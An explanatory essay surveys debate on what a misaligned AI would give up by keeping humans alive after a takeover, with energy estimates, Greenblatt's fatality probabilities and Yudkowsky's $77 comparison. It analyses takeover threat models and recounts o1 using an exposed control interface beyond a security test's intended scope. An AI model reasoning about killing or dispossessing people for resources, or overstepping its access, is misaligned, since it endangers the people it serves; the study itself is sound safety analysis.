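# What it would cost a misaligned AI to keep humans alive, compared with storing records of them

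## The question and the quantities it turns on

In a misaligned AI takeover, AI systems whose aims go against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. This has not happened, and researchers disagree about how likely it is. They also disagree about what would happen to the people alive at the time. Much of that argument is about how much energy, matter and time the AI would give up by keeping humans alive, and how much of that it could save by scanning their brains and storing the data.

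The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the storage option in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people. In his scenario, an AI covers the whole surface of the Earth with solar panels, reactors, supercomputers and rocket launchers. If human brains hold information relevant to its goals, it may take them apart, scan them and move the data to a "more efficient and secure storage format". Later writers have tried to quantify the alternatives. They mostly arrive at very small numbers but draw opposite conclusions from them.

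### What becomes of the people

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives three reasons why people might die: killing them may help the AI gain or keep power, the AI may actively want them dead, or its industry may kill them as it grows. The cost of keeping people alive matters mainly for the deaths from industry, since cheap food and shelter wouldn't save someone killed in the fighting.

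The solar system is large and people take up very little of it, so it isn't obvious why an AI's industry would kill everyone. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers an AI that is wholly indifferent to humans and can always use more energy and matter. Such an AI can use Earth as well as everything else, and Soares expects it to burn the biosphere (all life on Earth and the air, water and soil it depends on) so long as that yields more energy than the harvesting takes. Even if it left the biosphere alone, it might build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors orbiting the Sun that capture much of its light, and Earth would then freeze in the shade. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares add another hazard in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI starts out on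 Earth, next to oceans that it could boil off to cool its computers.

So an AI that expands in this way and gives people no thought ends up killing them. (It might have no wish to expand quickly. Greenblatt allows for that, but where several AIs hold power, one that wants fast growth is enough, unless the others coordinate with it or fight it.) Keeping people takes a deliberate act, and the AI has three to choose from:

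- It can leave Earth habitable. That means putting heavy industry elsewhere, or holding it to a level the climate can bear, and letting enough sunlight through for plants to grow.
- It can move people into habitats, sealed shelters on Earth or in space that keep them alive without the biosphere. It can then do as it likes with the rest of the planet.
- It can make brain records and let the bodies die. A brain record is stored information about one person's brain that no computer ever runs.

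Greenblatt ranks preserving Earth as the option that would take the most resources, followed by housing people in shelters and then uploading them. An upload is a brain record that a computer runs as a working simulation of the person. Running a record rather than only storing it changes both the technology and the resources needed.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes what it would take to record a brain's structure and to emulate a brain. To record the structure, researchers chemically fix the brain after death, cut it into slices often just tens of nanometres thick, image the slices and trace the neurons from one image to the next. The result is a wiring diagram, perhaps with labels for some of the molecules. An emulation is a model that works as the brain works, so it has to reproduce the causes inside the brain as well as the resulting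 behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer quite well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. Wiring alone does not determine how strongly a neuron responds or when it fires, so a record could be good enough to store but lack the detail needed to run an emulation. Neither a complete record of this kind nor an emulation exists for a human brain. By 2025, the largest piece of human brain that anyone had imaged in this detail measured about one cubic millimetre.

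A record needs only safe storage, while an upload needs memory, processors and power for as long as it runs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a mouse brain with simplified neurons would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second and one or two terabytes of memory. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes pointed out that an AI could also make uploads and leave them paused, which takes fewer resources than running them but is much the same as death if nobody ever resumes them. A paused upload needs only storage, as a brain record does. Greenblatt agreed that never being resumed is much the same as death, but expects an AI with any motive to run uploads to run a few, because that would take so few resources on a cosmic scale.

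### Sunlight and bodies, in watts

Of the things the AI would give up, energy is the easiest to put in numbers. The Sun shines in all directions. Picture a sphere centred on the Sun and just large enough to pass through the Earth. All the sunlight crosses that sphere, and Earth catches only what falls on a disc of its own width. Earth's share is therefore the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere. With R for Earth's radius and d for its distance from the Sun:

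πR² ÷ 4πd² = R² ÷ 4d² = (6.378 × 10⁶ m)² ÷ [4 × (1.496 × 10¹¹ m)²] ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth intercepts one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. The radius and distance used to calculate that fraction come from the International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015), which also sets the Sun's output at 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth therefore receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. The same result comes from multiplying the area of Earth's disc, 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres, by the 1,361 watts that fall on each square metre facing the Sun at Earth's distance. *The Solar Constant*, by Kennewell and McDonald, uses slightly different inputs and gives 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts.

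The same share turns up throughout the debate. Yudkowsky gives it as 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He got the number from OpenAI's o1 model, then checked its size against the radius and distance. Yudkowsky and Soares correctly give the fraction as one part in 2.2 billion on their book's website, but the percentage they print there, 0.0000045 percent, is 100 times too large and should be 0.000000045 percent.

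Human bodies need far less than this. A diet of 2,000 to 3,000 kilocalories a day comes to 100 to 150 watts, by the conversion in UC San Diego's physics lecture *The Human Machine* (2016), and the brain takes about 20 of those watts. Yudkowsky and Soares use 100 watts per person and eight billion people, which makes 800 gigawatts, or 8 × 10¹¹ watts. That is about 5 millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's whole output. Rounding the population to eight billion makes little difference. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a projection of 8.2 billion people for July 2026 and a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092, and even the peak would only raise the total to 1,060 gigawatts.

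The 100 watts cover only the energy in the food a person eats, and producing that food takes more. According to FAO's *Food balance sheets 2010–2023*, the world's food supply in 2023 came to 3,016 kilocalories per person per day, or 146 watts, counting only what was available for people to eat. About 35 percent of all cereals went to feed animals. Plants store only a small fraction of the light that falls on them, so a habitat that grew its food under lamps would need many times 100 watts for each resident, before any heating, pumping or recycling of air. Yudkowsky writes that 800 gigawatts "would suffice to go on operating our living flesh". That is enough to run the bodies themselves, but it is only a minimum for keeping people alive, and the real figure is probably much higher.

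| | Power (watts) | Share of Earth's sunlight | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 billion times as much | 1 |
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| World food supply in 2023, at 146 watts each for 8.2 billion people | 1.2 × 10¹² | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Eight billion bodies at 100 watts | 8 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
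| One body at 100 watts | 100 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ |

The difference between the second and fourth rows is the main reason to treat a habitable Earth and a set of habitats as separate options. Leaving Earth all its sunlight takes more than 200,000 times the power that human bodies use, and building a Dyson swarm with a gap for Earth would also take some engineering. Even if habitats needed a hundred times the energy in their occupants' food, eight billion people would use 80 terawatts, less than a two-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

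### What "cost" can mean

Writers in this debate use the word "cost" for three different measures, often without saying which.

Some mean a share of everything the AI has, which depends on what "everything" includes and when the share is measured. For an AI that controls the whole output of the Sun, 800 gigawatts is two parts in a million billion. For an AI that has just begun to build and captures one percent of the sunlight reaching Earth, or 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts, it is about one part in 2,200. That share is still small, but large enough for a planner to notice.

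Others mean an absolute amount, and with it the opportunity cost, which is what the same resources would have achieved in their best alternative use. A tiny share of vast resources can still be a large amount. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would spare 800 gigawatts only if it cared about the result more than about anything else it could achieve with that power. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes calculated an opportunity cost in computation. If a kilogram of matter can perform 10³⁵ operations a second, and keeping an 80-kilogram person in minimal comfort ties up a hundred times that person's weight, then each second of one human life displaces about 10³⁹ operations, or some three billion years of work by all the computers that now exist. The result depends on the assumed density of computation, which is far beyond that of any machine yet built. It does not depend on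 the AI's total resources, because eight tonnes of matter could do the same work whether the AI owned one planet or a billion galaxies.

Some ways of keeping humans alive would also delay the AI's expansion into space. The reachable universe consists of the galaxies that a probe leaving now could still get to, and their number falls over time because the universe is expanding. An AI that stops to gather people into habitats, or that spares the Earth by starting its largest works on the Moon and Mercury, sets out later and reaches fewer galaxies. Providing food and power uses resources continuously, whereas the delay happens once, at the start, and permanently reduces what the AI can reach.

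Converting between measures can cause confusion, because a month's delay, a billionth of all resources and a whole galaxy can all be correct measures of the same decision. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, which he converts to a share of probably well under a billionth of all the resources the AI will ever reach. Another commenter converted a share of about that size back into an amount. If sparing the Earth took a billionth of the reachable galaxies, that could still be one entire galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. If those stars were as bright as the Sun, they would give off about 4 × 10³⁷ watts, some 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than all human bodies use.

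Whether storing brain records costs much less than keeping people alive depends on how cost is measured. A living body uses 100 watts, while a stored record needs almost no power. The two options differ little in delay, because the AI has to find and collect people before its industry kills them, whether it then houses or scans them. Greenblatt had estimated the gap in cost at about three orders of magnitude, which a commenter found implausibly small given the difference between keeping generations of humans alive and keeping them "on ice". Greenblatt replied that for a patient AI, delay is the largest cost of either option, and the two delays look comparable. That reasoning doesn't hold for an AI that discounts the future steeply or is in an industrial race with other AIs, since a month's delay may matter much more to it than the loss of a billionth of its resources.

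## The view that living humans cost too little to be worth killing

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was the first to put numbers on this view, in a 2023 comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*. Soares had argued there that an indifferent AI would use up the Earth because it would gain something by doing so. Christiano guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion.

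Most of that gain is speed. An AI that builds industry as fast as it can will wreck the human habitat and kill a lot of people along the way, and Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow it down by something closer to a month than a year. Soares had also pointed to the energy in living things, but Christiano called that a rounding error next to the delay. For a very powerful AI, he thought the same of the danger that people might fight back. Even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and bring the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion. (Carl Shulman, who joined the discussion, reckoned that several AI guards for every person would not cost much compared with feeding the people.)

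Christiano converted a trillionth into money to show how little it is. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of that is $100 for all of humanity, and a billionth is $100,000. Most societies would willingly spend far more than $100 a year on aims that few people make a high priority, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that feature in the culture but almost certainly don't exist.

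If an AI's aims are nearly that varied, even its small preferences about people will decide whether they live, because keeping them alive would take an even smaller share of its resources. A slight preference for human survival would be enough to save people from its industry, but Christiano was explicit that the AI could instead have a slight preference for something incompatible with their survival, which would be enough to kill them. Humans, for example, spend some money on the welfare of chickens but far more on eating them. Still, he thought it hard to be confident that an AI would not care at all about the civilisation that built it, since preferences form in messy ways. He could imagine putting the chance that it cares a little as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent.

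An AI with no such preference might still keep people alive if someone else would reward it for doing so. Humans elsewhere who kept control of their own AI might give up far more than a billionth of a universe to improve people's odds in cases like this one. They could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that treat people kindly. An AI that can't rule out being in such a simulation then has something to gain from kindness. Christiano also appealed to evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent should give some weight to the values of distant civilisations because agents that reason similarly will then tend to give weight to its values. Soares replied that this had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely.

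Christiano nevertheless put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent. He thought most of that risk came from fighting, or from an AI with some other strong preference, and less from an AI that doesn't care about people and kills them for their resources.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from September 2025, turns the same reasoning into a set of probabilities. Greenblatt calls them low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and every figure in them is a guess. Greenblatt counts people as dead if they are changed without their informed consent into someone very different, or uploaded when they would still object after thinking it over, even though they continue to exist in some form. Greenblatt defines extinction as the takeover causing every human's death within 300 years.

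A tiny motivation to keep people alive can save them from industrial expansion, but it does little to prevent deaths from Greenblatt's other two causes, the takeover itself and an AI that wants people dead. Suppose killing large numbers of people raised an AI's chance of a successful takeover by one in a million. The AI would value that increase a thousand times as much as a billionth of its future resources, so if it would give up only a billionth to keep people alive, it would kill them.

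A motivation that small might not protect the Earth, either. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the planet would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's long-run resources, and that keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth. Sheltering their bodies would take an amount somewhere between the two. An AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while it moved people in, and then resume expanding. After that, keeping them alive would take almost none of its resources. In the comments on the notes, Greenblatt estimates that giving humans a star for the long term would use less than 10⁻²⁰ of all galactic resources.

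To get from costs to deaths, Greenblatt starts with an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a small motivation to keep people alive, whether it cares about them itself or expects someone to pay. There is then about a 20 percent chance that such a motivation turns out not to be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, or roughly a 70 percent chance that people are safe from industry. Two adjustments raise this a little:

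- The AI may have a large motivation, which Greenblatt defines as more than a thousandth and gives a 30 percent chance. Allowing for this cuts the 20 percent chance of failure to about 15, and 0.85 × 0.85 makes 0.72.
- The AI may not want to expand quickly in the first place.

That leaves about a 25 percent chance that industry kills a high fraction of people, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. Greenblatt's expected death toll from industry is about 30 percent of the population. Half of that comes from extinction, and the rest comes about equally from futures where most people die and futures where a smaller fraction does.

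| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| The AI wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 8% | 4% | no figure |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | no figure | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | no figure | about 25% | about 50% |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, close to Greenblatt's total of about 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds about 26 percentage points and brings the expected death toll to about half of everyone alive.

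The row for the takeover is probably the least certain. Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill most people or almost nobody. A weaker AI would have more reason to kill, since it couldn't be sure of winning otherwise, and failed attempts along the way could also be deadly. But an AI may want human allies for a while. Greenblatt was partly persuaded by the record of human coups, which usually kill a small fraction of the population. Several commenters objected that coup leaders, unlike an AI, need people to rule over. Greenblatt answered that leaders of countries whose wealth is mostly mineral don't need many citizens either, and that keeping a coup bloodless is often the plotters' best strategy.

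John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, doubts that the causes of death can stay so separate. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. For industry to kill billions and leave the rest alive, the AI would have to care enough about people to disarm them without killing them, but too little to mind killing them by accident. Levin thinks that combination is unlikely. Airliner accidents have a similar pattern. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

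Levin therefore expects that either few people or nearly everyone will die. Counting futures with and without a takeover, he gives a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1 percent of people, and an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent. The remaining 29 percent covers extinction and cases where a tiny remnant lives on in something like a zoo. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89 percent of people to die. This reasoning is weaker if the AI is as far ahead as Christiano supposes, because an AI that people can't even inconvenience has no need to exterminate them when they resist.

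### Impatience, races and neglect

Greenblatt estimates a 20 percent chance that a small motivation to keep humans alive would not be enough. This estimate covers three situations, and the argument that humans take too few resources to be worth killing fails for a different reason in each.

An AI might be impatient, valuing later results less than earlier ones. Greenblatt sets the threshold at an AI that would lose much more than one part in a million of the value of its plans from a month's delay. Even an AI that discounts the future by just 1 percent a year would far exceed that, losing about 0.08 percent, or 800 parts in a million. Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI has less to gain from one and more reason to accept a deal from humans. That seems right for steep impatience, but an AI that discounts by 1 percent a year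 would want to take over almost as much as a perfectly patient one. It would still need a motivation close to Greenblatt's "large" category to accept the delay.

Delay could also matter if several AIs are racing one another. A few days' delay makes almost no difference to the total resources AIs can eventually reach, but it can greatly change how they divide them. If one AI pauses to build shelters for people and its rival doesn't, the rival may end up with a much larger share. Christiano considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Competing AIs might also seize resources from people in order to win. Soares replied that he did not particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources, and suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive lead. The AIs could avoid the problem by all agreeing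 to wait, so this exception applies only if they can't coordinate.

An AI might also care slightly about people and never act on it. Greenblatt observes that human organisations almost never do a good job on aims that are tiny, need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work, since somebody has to notice the aim and organise the effort. This also weakens Christiano's $100 comparison, because although societies do spend more than that on the aims he lists, there are many others on which nobody has ever spent anything. Greenblatt finds it plausible but unlikely that an AI would neglect people in this way, and suggests that an AI already running a huge industrial expansion might be better placed than a human organisation to attend to small things.

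Levin questions whether a rogue AI would calculate what it would lose by keeping humans alive. He writes that when today's systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona. He expects a significant fraction of misaligned AIs to behave more like these personas than like a planner counting the galaxies at stake. Such an AI might kill everyone even if it stood to lose a great deal and put itself at great risk by doing so.

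### What it means to care slightly

The deeper dispute is about what a slight motivation is. Suppose that an AI will eventually control resources R, and that keeping people alive would use up a fraction f of them. It could care about people in either of these ways:

- It sets aside a share s of whatever it has. It then keeps people alive if s > f, however large R is.
- It values their survival as much as a fixed quantity v of resources. It then keeps them alive only if v > f × R.

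A tiny f makes survival easy on the share reading, but it may not help on the fixed-quantity reading, because R is so large. If R is a billion galaxies and f is a billionth, v has to be more than one galaxy. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on something like the fixed-quantity reading in their argument about 800 gigawatts on the If Anyone Builds It website.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* accused Greenblatt of treating a slight preference for keeping humans alive as a willingness to devote a small share of resources to it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples, unless they want variety or each additional peach is worth less to them than the one before. Similarly, an AI could prefer a world with people in it, other things being equal, and still choose an extra galaxy over keeping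 them alive every time. The commenter concluded that small motivations are insufficient by default, and that an AI's preferences would need some extra feature to make them count.

Another reader of the notes gave the example of an AI that counts each human it kills as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. For this AI, killing eight billion people is as bad as losing eight million stars. The reader offered this as a case where the AI would slow its expansion to spare people, and it would, as long as the delay lost it fewer than eight million stars. But the hundred billion stars of a single galaxy are worth 12,500 times as much to this AI as everyone alive. In a reachable universe of a billion such galaxies, eight million stars are less than a tenth of a trillionth of the total. That is below the bottom of Christiano's range for the gain, so an AI with these preferences would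 kill everyone if his estimate is right.

Greenblatt replied that he had meant the share reading from the start. By a small motivation he means that the AI cares enough to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, and would still give up that share if it learned it was extremely rich. He would call the apple case a "slight preference" and agrees that the size of the universe can outweigh it. He doesn't think the share reading requires diminishing returns or a taste for variety, since an AI might simply respect what existing beings want, as people often do. He suggests that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, or kill aliens to take their planet when leaving them alone would mean giving up so little. Greenblatt accepts that an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged would not keep people alive for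 their own sake.

This settles what the words mean, but not which kind of caring an AI would have. One commenter called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to share the human habit of ignoring how much is at stake, since that habit would damage many of its other abilities. Greenblatt answered only that it isn't obvious that advanced minds must value resources in proportion to their amount. The human examples give him some support, but no human has ever had a galaxy to gain by killing someone, so what people say they would do is weak evidence even of how people would act.

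The share reading also has problems. An AI might want to give similar shares to a vast number of other things, and the galaxies it lost by slowing down might then exceed everything it had set aside for humans. If it cares about whales and chimpanzees as much as about people, it has far more to protect than eight billion human bodies. The commenter with the peaches also asked why, if tiny motivations can decide what happens to the Earth, the decisive one should be a wish to preserve it. The AI might instead have a tiny wish to make the Earth more beautiful, or to maximise its economy, in a way that kills everyone. Greenblatt replied that the AI could do something destructive with the planet and still keep people alive with few resources, which again means moving them into shelters.

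After further discussion, Greenblatt became somewhat more pessimistic. He put the chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive at about 35 percent. He gave a 75 percent chance that trade would provide the same incentive, provided that AIs care about trading with parties they can never meet and that nobody offers more for some other outcome. If those conditions held and the two chances were independent, at least one incentive would exist 84 percent of the time, close to the 85 percent he started from. But Greenblatt agreed that the two are correlated, because if humans on reflection wouldn't care about rescuing other humans, both would be less likely.

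He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from about 25 percent to 35 percent, and of the chance that it causes something effectively like extinction from 15 percent to 25 percent. Much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction. With the new figure, the chances of extinction from the three causes add up to about a third instead of a quarter. Greenblatt had also estimated about a third in 2023. Under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50 percent chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99 percent of people after a takeover, and a two-in-three chance that it would then kill everyone. He later edited the 50 percent down to 20 percent.

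## The view that an indifferent AI will not pay even a tiny cost

Christiano's and Greenblatt's arguments both depend on the AI having some reason, however weak, to keep people alive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect it to have none. They argue that an AI won't give up any resources for human survival if it gains nothing from it, so it doesn't matter whether keeping people alive would take a thousandth of its resources or a trillionth.

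### A request for $77

Yudkowsky made the case in 2024 with a comparison to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, whose fortune he put at $170 billion. An AI that left a gap in its Dyson swarm so that sunlight still reached Earth would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The same share of Arnault's fortune is

4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ × $170,000,000,000 ≈ $77

Arnault could send a stranger $77 without noticing the loss, but he would need a reason to want the stranger to have it. Giving money away at random wouldn't help the stranger much, because Arnault could make only about 2.2 billion payments of $77 before he ran out of money, and there are far more than 2.2 billion things he could spend $77 on.

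Yudkowsky was answering a claim he attributes to effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. They say that even an AI with no concern for people would leave the Earth alone, because the solar system is so large that the AI would have no use for one small planet. The Arnault comparison shows that this does not follow. An AI that leaves the gap has slightly less energy for everything it wants, and it will accept that loss only if it wants something that depends on sunlight reaching the Earth.

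The $77 comparison isn't evidence about whether an AI will care about people. Yudkowsky thinks it won't, but he says that showing this takes a different, longer argument. One reader of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, split the case into three claims: people will build a superintelligence, it won't value them for their own sake, and it will kill them. The comparison supports only the step from the second claim to the third.

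Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did care, the solar system wouldn't need to be large, since 800 gigawatts is a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth alone. That's right for an AI that cares a good deal, but size could decide the outcome if the AI cares only very slightly. The share of its energy that an AI needs to keep people alive is about two billion times smaller if it controls the whole Sun than if it has only Earth's sunlight. A large solar system therefore reduces how much an AI has to care in order to keep people alive, though it can't make an indifferent AI care.

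Several readers disliked the choice of Arnault because he has given around $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another reader recalled that in an earlier version of the essay, the example was Bill Gates, and the reply to this objection was that Gates gives money away for his own purposes, but a stranger who simply asks him for some gets nothing.

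A better objection is that people would be asking to keep something they already have, not asking for a gift. The reader who raised this imagined the founder of a company that makes $77 a year. Arnault takes the company over, builds it into one that makes $170 billion a year, and the founder asks for a pension of $77 a year to avoid starving. A human Arnault would probably agree. The reader conceded that a superintelligence might not. I think the example works because most people feel they owe something to a person they have dispossessed, and that feeling is already a form of care, which an indifferent AI would lack.

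A defender of the essay replied that humans would be only one of the AI's many predecessors, which would include every earlier AI, and each might want its own Earth. Others answered that humans differ from most candidates for charity because they already exist, so the AI can't avoid deciding what happens to them. This makes an AI less likely to overlook people, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to decide in their favour.

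### Whether the AI would want all the sunlight

An AI that doesn't care about people will still leave them alone if it has no use for what they need. It might need only a few gigawatts of power. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his argument depends on at least one AI wanting all the sunlight, and he gives commercial and technical reasons to expect this.

If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and training for hard problems rewards persistence. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which was supposed to break into a piece of software and steal a secret during a security test, but the software had failed to start. o1 scanned the network, found a control interface the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to start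 a new copy of the software with a command that printed the secret.

The technical reasons are that an AI with modest goals may still end up using vast resources. A lazy AI might build a successor that isn't lazy, because that is an easy way to get its work done. And if training leaves an AI with a hundred different wants, extra energy will probably always help with at least one of them, which would be enough to make it enclose the Sun to capture its energy.

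One commenter offered HexHex as a counterexample, a program trained only to maximise its chance of winning the board game Hex. Once it is sure to win, it takes more moves than it needs to. When its developers penalised slow wins, it either played as before or played worse. So a system can be very good at something without taking every available advantage. But HexHex's training rewarded slow wins as much as quick ones, whereas an AI with even one open-ended goal would lose something by leaving any star unused.

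### Why trade might not save people

Yudkowsky compares people offering an AI something in exchange for their sunlight to raising $77 by selling Arnault an Oreo cookie. Even if Arnault would get more than $77 of value from the cookie, he won't pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere.

The usual reply is the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in the early nineteenth century. Two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates this with a human and an AI that can each make hamburgers and cat videos, at these costs in energy:

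| | One hamburger | One cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

The AI is far more efficient at making both hamburgers and videos. But the AI could make four hamburgers with the energy it needs to make one video, while the human could make only one hamburger with the energy they need to make a video. Suppose the human makes a video and trades it for two of the AI's hamburgers. The human gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

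The AI and the human are both better off than if they had left each other alone. But suppose the AI can take the human's 10,000 joules. It can then make 500 videos. Taking the joules gains it a thousand times the 10 joules it saved by trading, minus whatever energy it uses to take them. Ricardo's law still holds, because it compares trade only with no trade.

Yudkowsky says the arithmetic behind Ricardo's law assumes, without stating it, that everyone's labour will continue to exist. The law didn't save horses from the glue factory once cars arrived, because a horse's work didn't always pay for its hay. Nor did it protect Native Americans, whose land could be worth more to Europeans than trade with them.

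*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* agrees with the conclusion but identifies a different assumption. In Ricardo's model, each country compares trade with self-sufficiency, so each must own itself and be free to refuse. Horses never had that freedom, so the theory doesn't apply to them. Being productive wouldn't necessarily help people either. If they could make better use of $77 of sunlight than a superintelligence could, the superintelligence might force them to work instead of paying them.

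Even an AI that respected property might not pay people enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but not how much anyone earns. *Comparative advantage and AI* likens people's need for food, space and oxygen to a minimum wage. In the hamburger example, 10,000 joules are worth one hamburger to the human and 2,000 hamburgers to the AI, so the AI could easily outbid the human for energy. It could also use the energy to run more copies of itself, leaving fewer tasks that it was too busy to do. Soares expects an AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

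Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, accepts most of these assumptions and reaches a more hopeful answer. His AI gives no weight to human welfare, wants the zinc that people produce, and is too strong for them to punish or escape. It can seize everything at once and gain S, after which people have little reason to produce and it collects only s in each later period. Or it can tax them and collect T in every period, where S > T > s. If δ is the value it places today on a unit of income one period later, between 0 and 1, taxing is at least as good as seizing when

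δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, with S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the AI taxes people if δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be patient, and so to rule as a "rational autocrat" that keeps its subjects productive.

The result depends on T, the tax, being larger than s, the AI's income after seizing everything. Thompson uses comparative advantage to argue that human labour is valuable, because the AI's processing power has better uses than making zinc. But if the AI can replace people with machines that get more out of the same land and energy, s is greater than T, and seizing is better however patient the AI is. Thompson's model may well describe a period when AIs still need human workers, but the protection it describes is much weaker after that.

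Some critics think Yudkowsky ignores the costs of using force. One commenter on the Arnault essay noted that countries with almost no army live safely beside much stronger ones, because war usually costs more than a bargain. Another, under *Comparative advantage and AI*, argued that humans would gladly give mosquitoes stored blood if they stopped biting people, and that this doesn't happen because mosquitoes can't make a deal, not because they are weak. The reply was that an AI would have to get rid of people only once and would then have their land and energy for good. Whether force is worthwhile for the AI depends largely on how hard people would be to defeat, but after a takeover it would already have done most of the fighting.

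### Forty-one stones and an anthill

The If Anyone Builds It website makes the same argument with everyday examples instead of billionaires. You could keep forty-one stones in your house with almost no effort, but you almost certainly don't. Most people also don't put out sugar for the nearest anthill, though a little would give it more food than it needs. An AI could do many things that take negligible resources, and it would need a reason to make keeping humans alive one of them.

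The anthill is the closer comparison, since ants can benefit from help and stones can't. But humans would need more from the AI than ants need from people, because an anthill usually survives if people ignore it, and humans would not survive an AI that ignored them while it used up the Earth.

The website claims that human survival would have to matter more to the AI than every other use of 800 gigawatts. This is true if the AI has a single aim that never becomes less worthwhile, such as running ever more computers, because every other use of the power would serve that aim equally well. But the AI may have many aims, each of which matters less the more the AI has already done for it. An AI with the Sun's whole output has enough power for about 480 trillion uses of 800 gigawatts each, and human survival would then only have to matter more than the least valuable of them.

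An AI could care about people's survival and still not care enough to keep them alive. One reader of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* imagined an AI willing to pay $1 for a person's survival. In an economy that is rapidly taking the Earth apart, air and food would no longer be free because they would have to be manufactured, and a place in a space habitat would cost more than $1.

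### How likely it is that an AI cares exactly nothing

If an AI cares nothing for people and can always use more energy, Yudkowsky's argument is valid, and the AI would not keep people alive however little energy that took. Critics accept this. One called it obvious and complained that Yudkowsky should instead have answered Christiano, who thinks an AI might care a little about people.

Soares believes that making an AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it grows more capable and reflects on its aims, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Even a very weak preference has to be for the right thing. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on the book's website, describes an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". Its other preferences might distort this one, much as people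 who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children. It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity's destruction. It might count almost all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them.

These examples are better evidence that humans wouldn't have a good future than that they wouldn't survive. In some of the page's other scenarios, the AI separates people so that they can't kill one another, or governs them for tens of thousands of years according to the values of the 2020s. Those people might be miserable, but the AI would be using resources to keep them alive.

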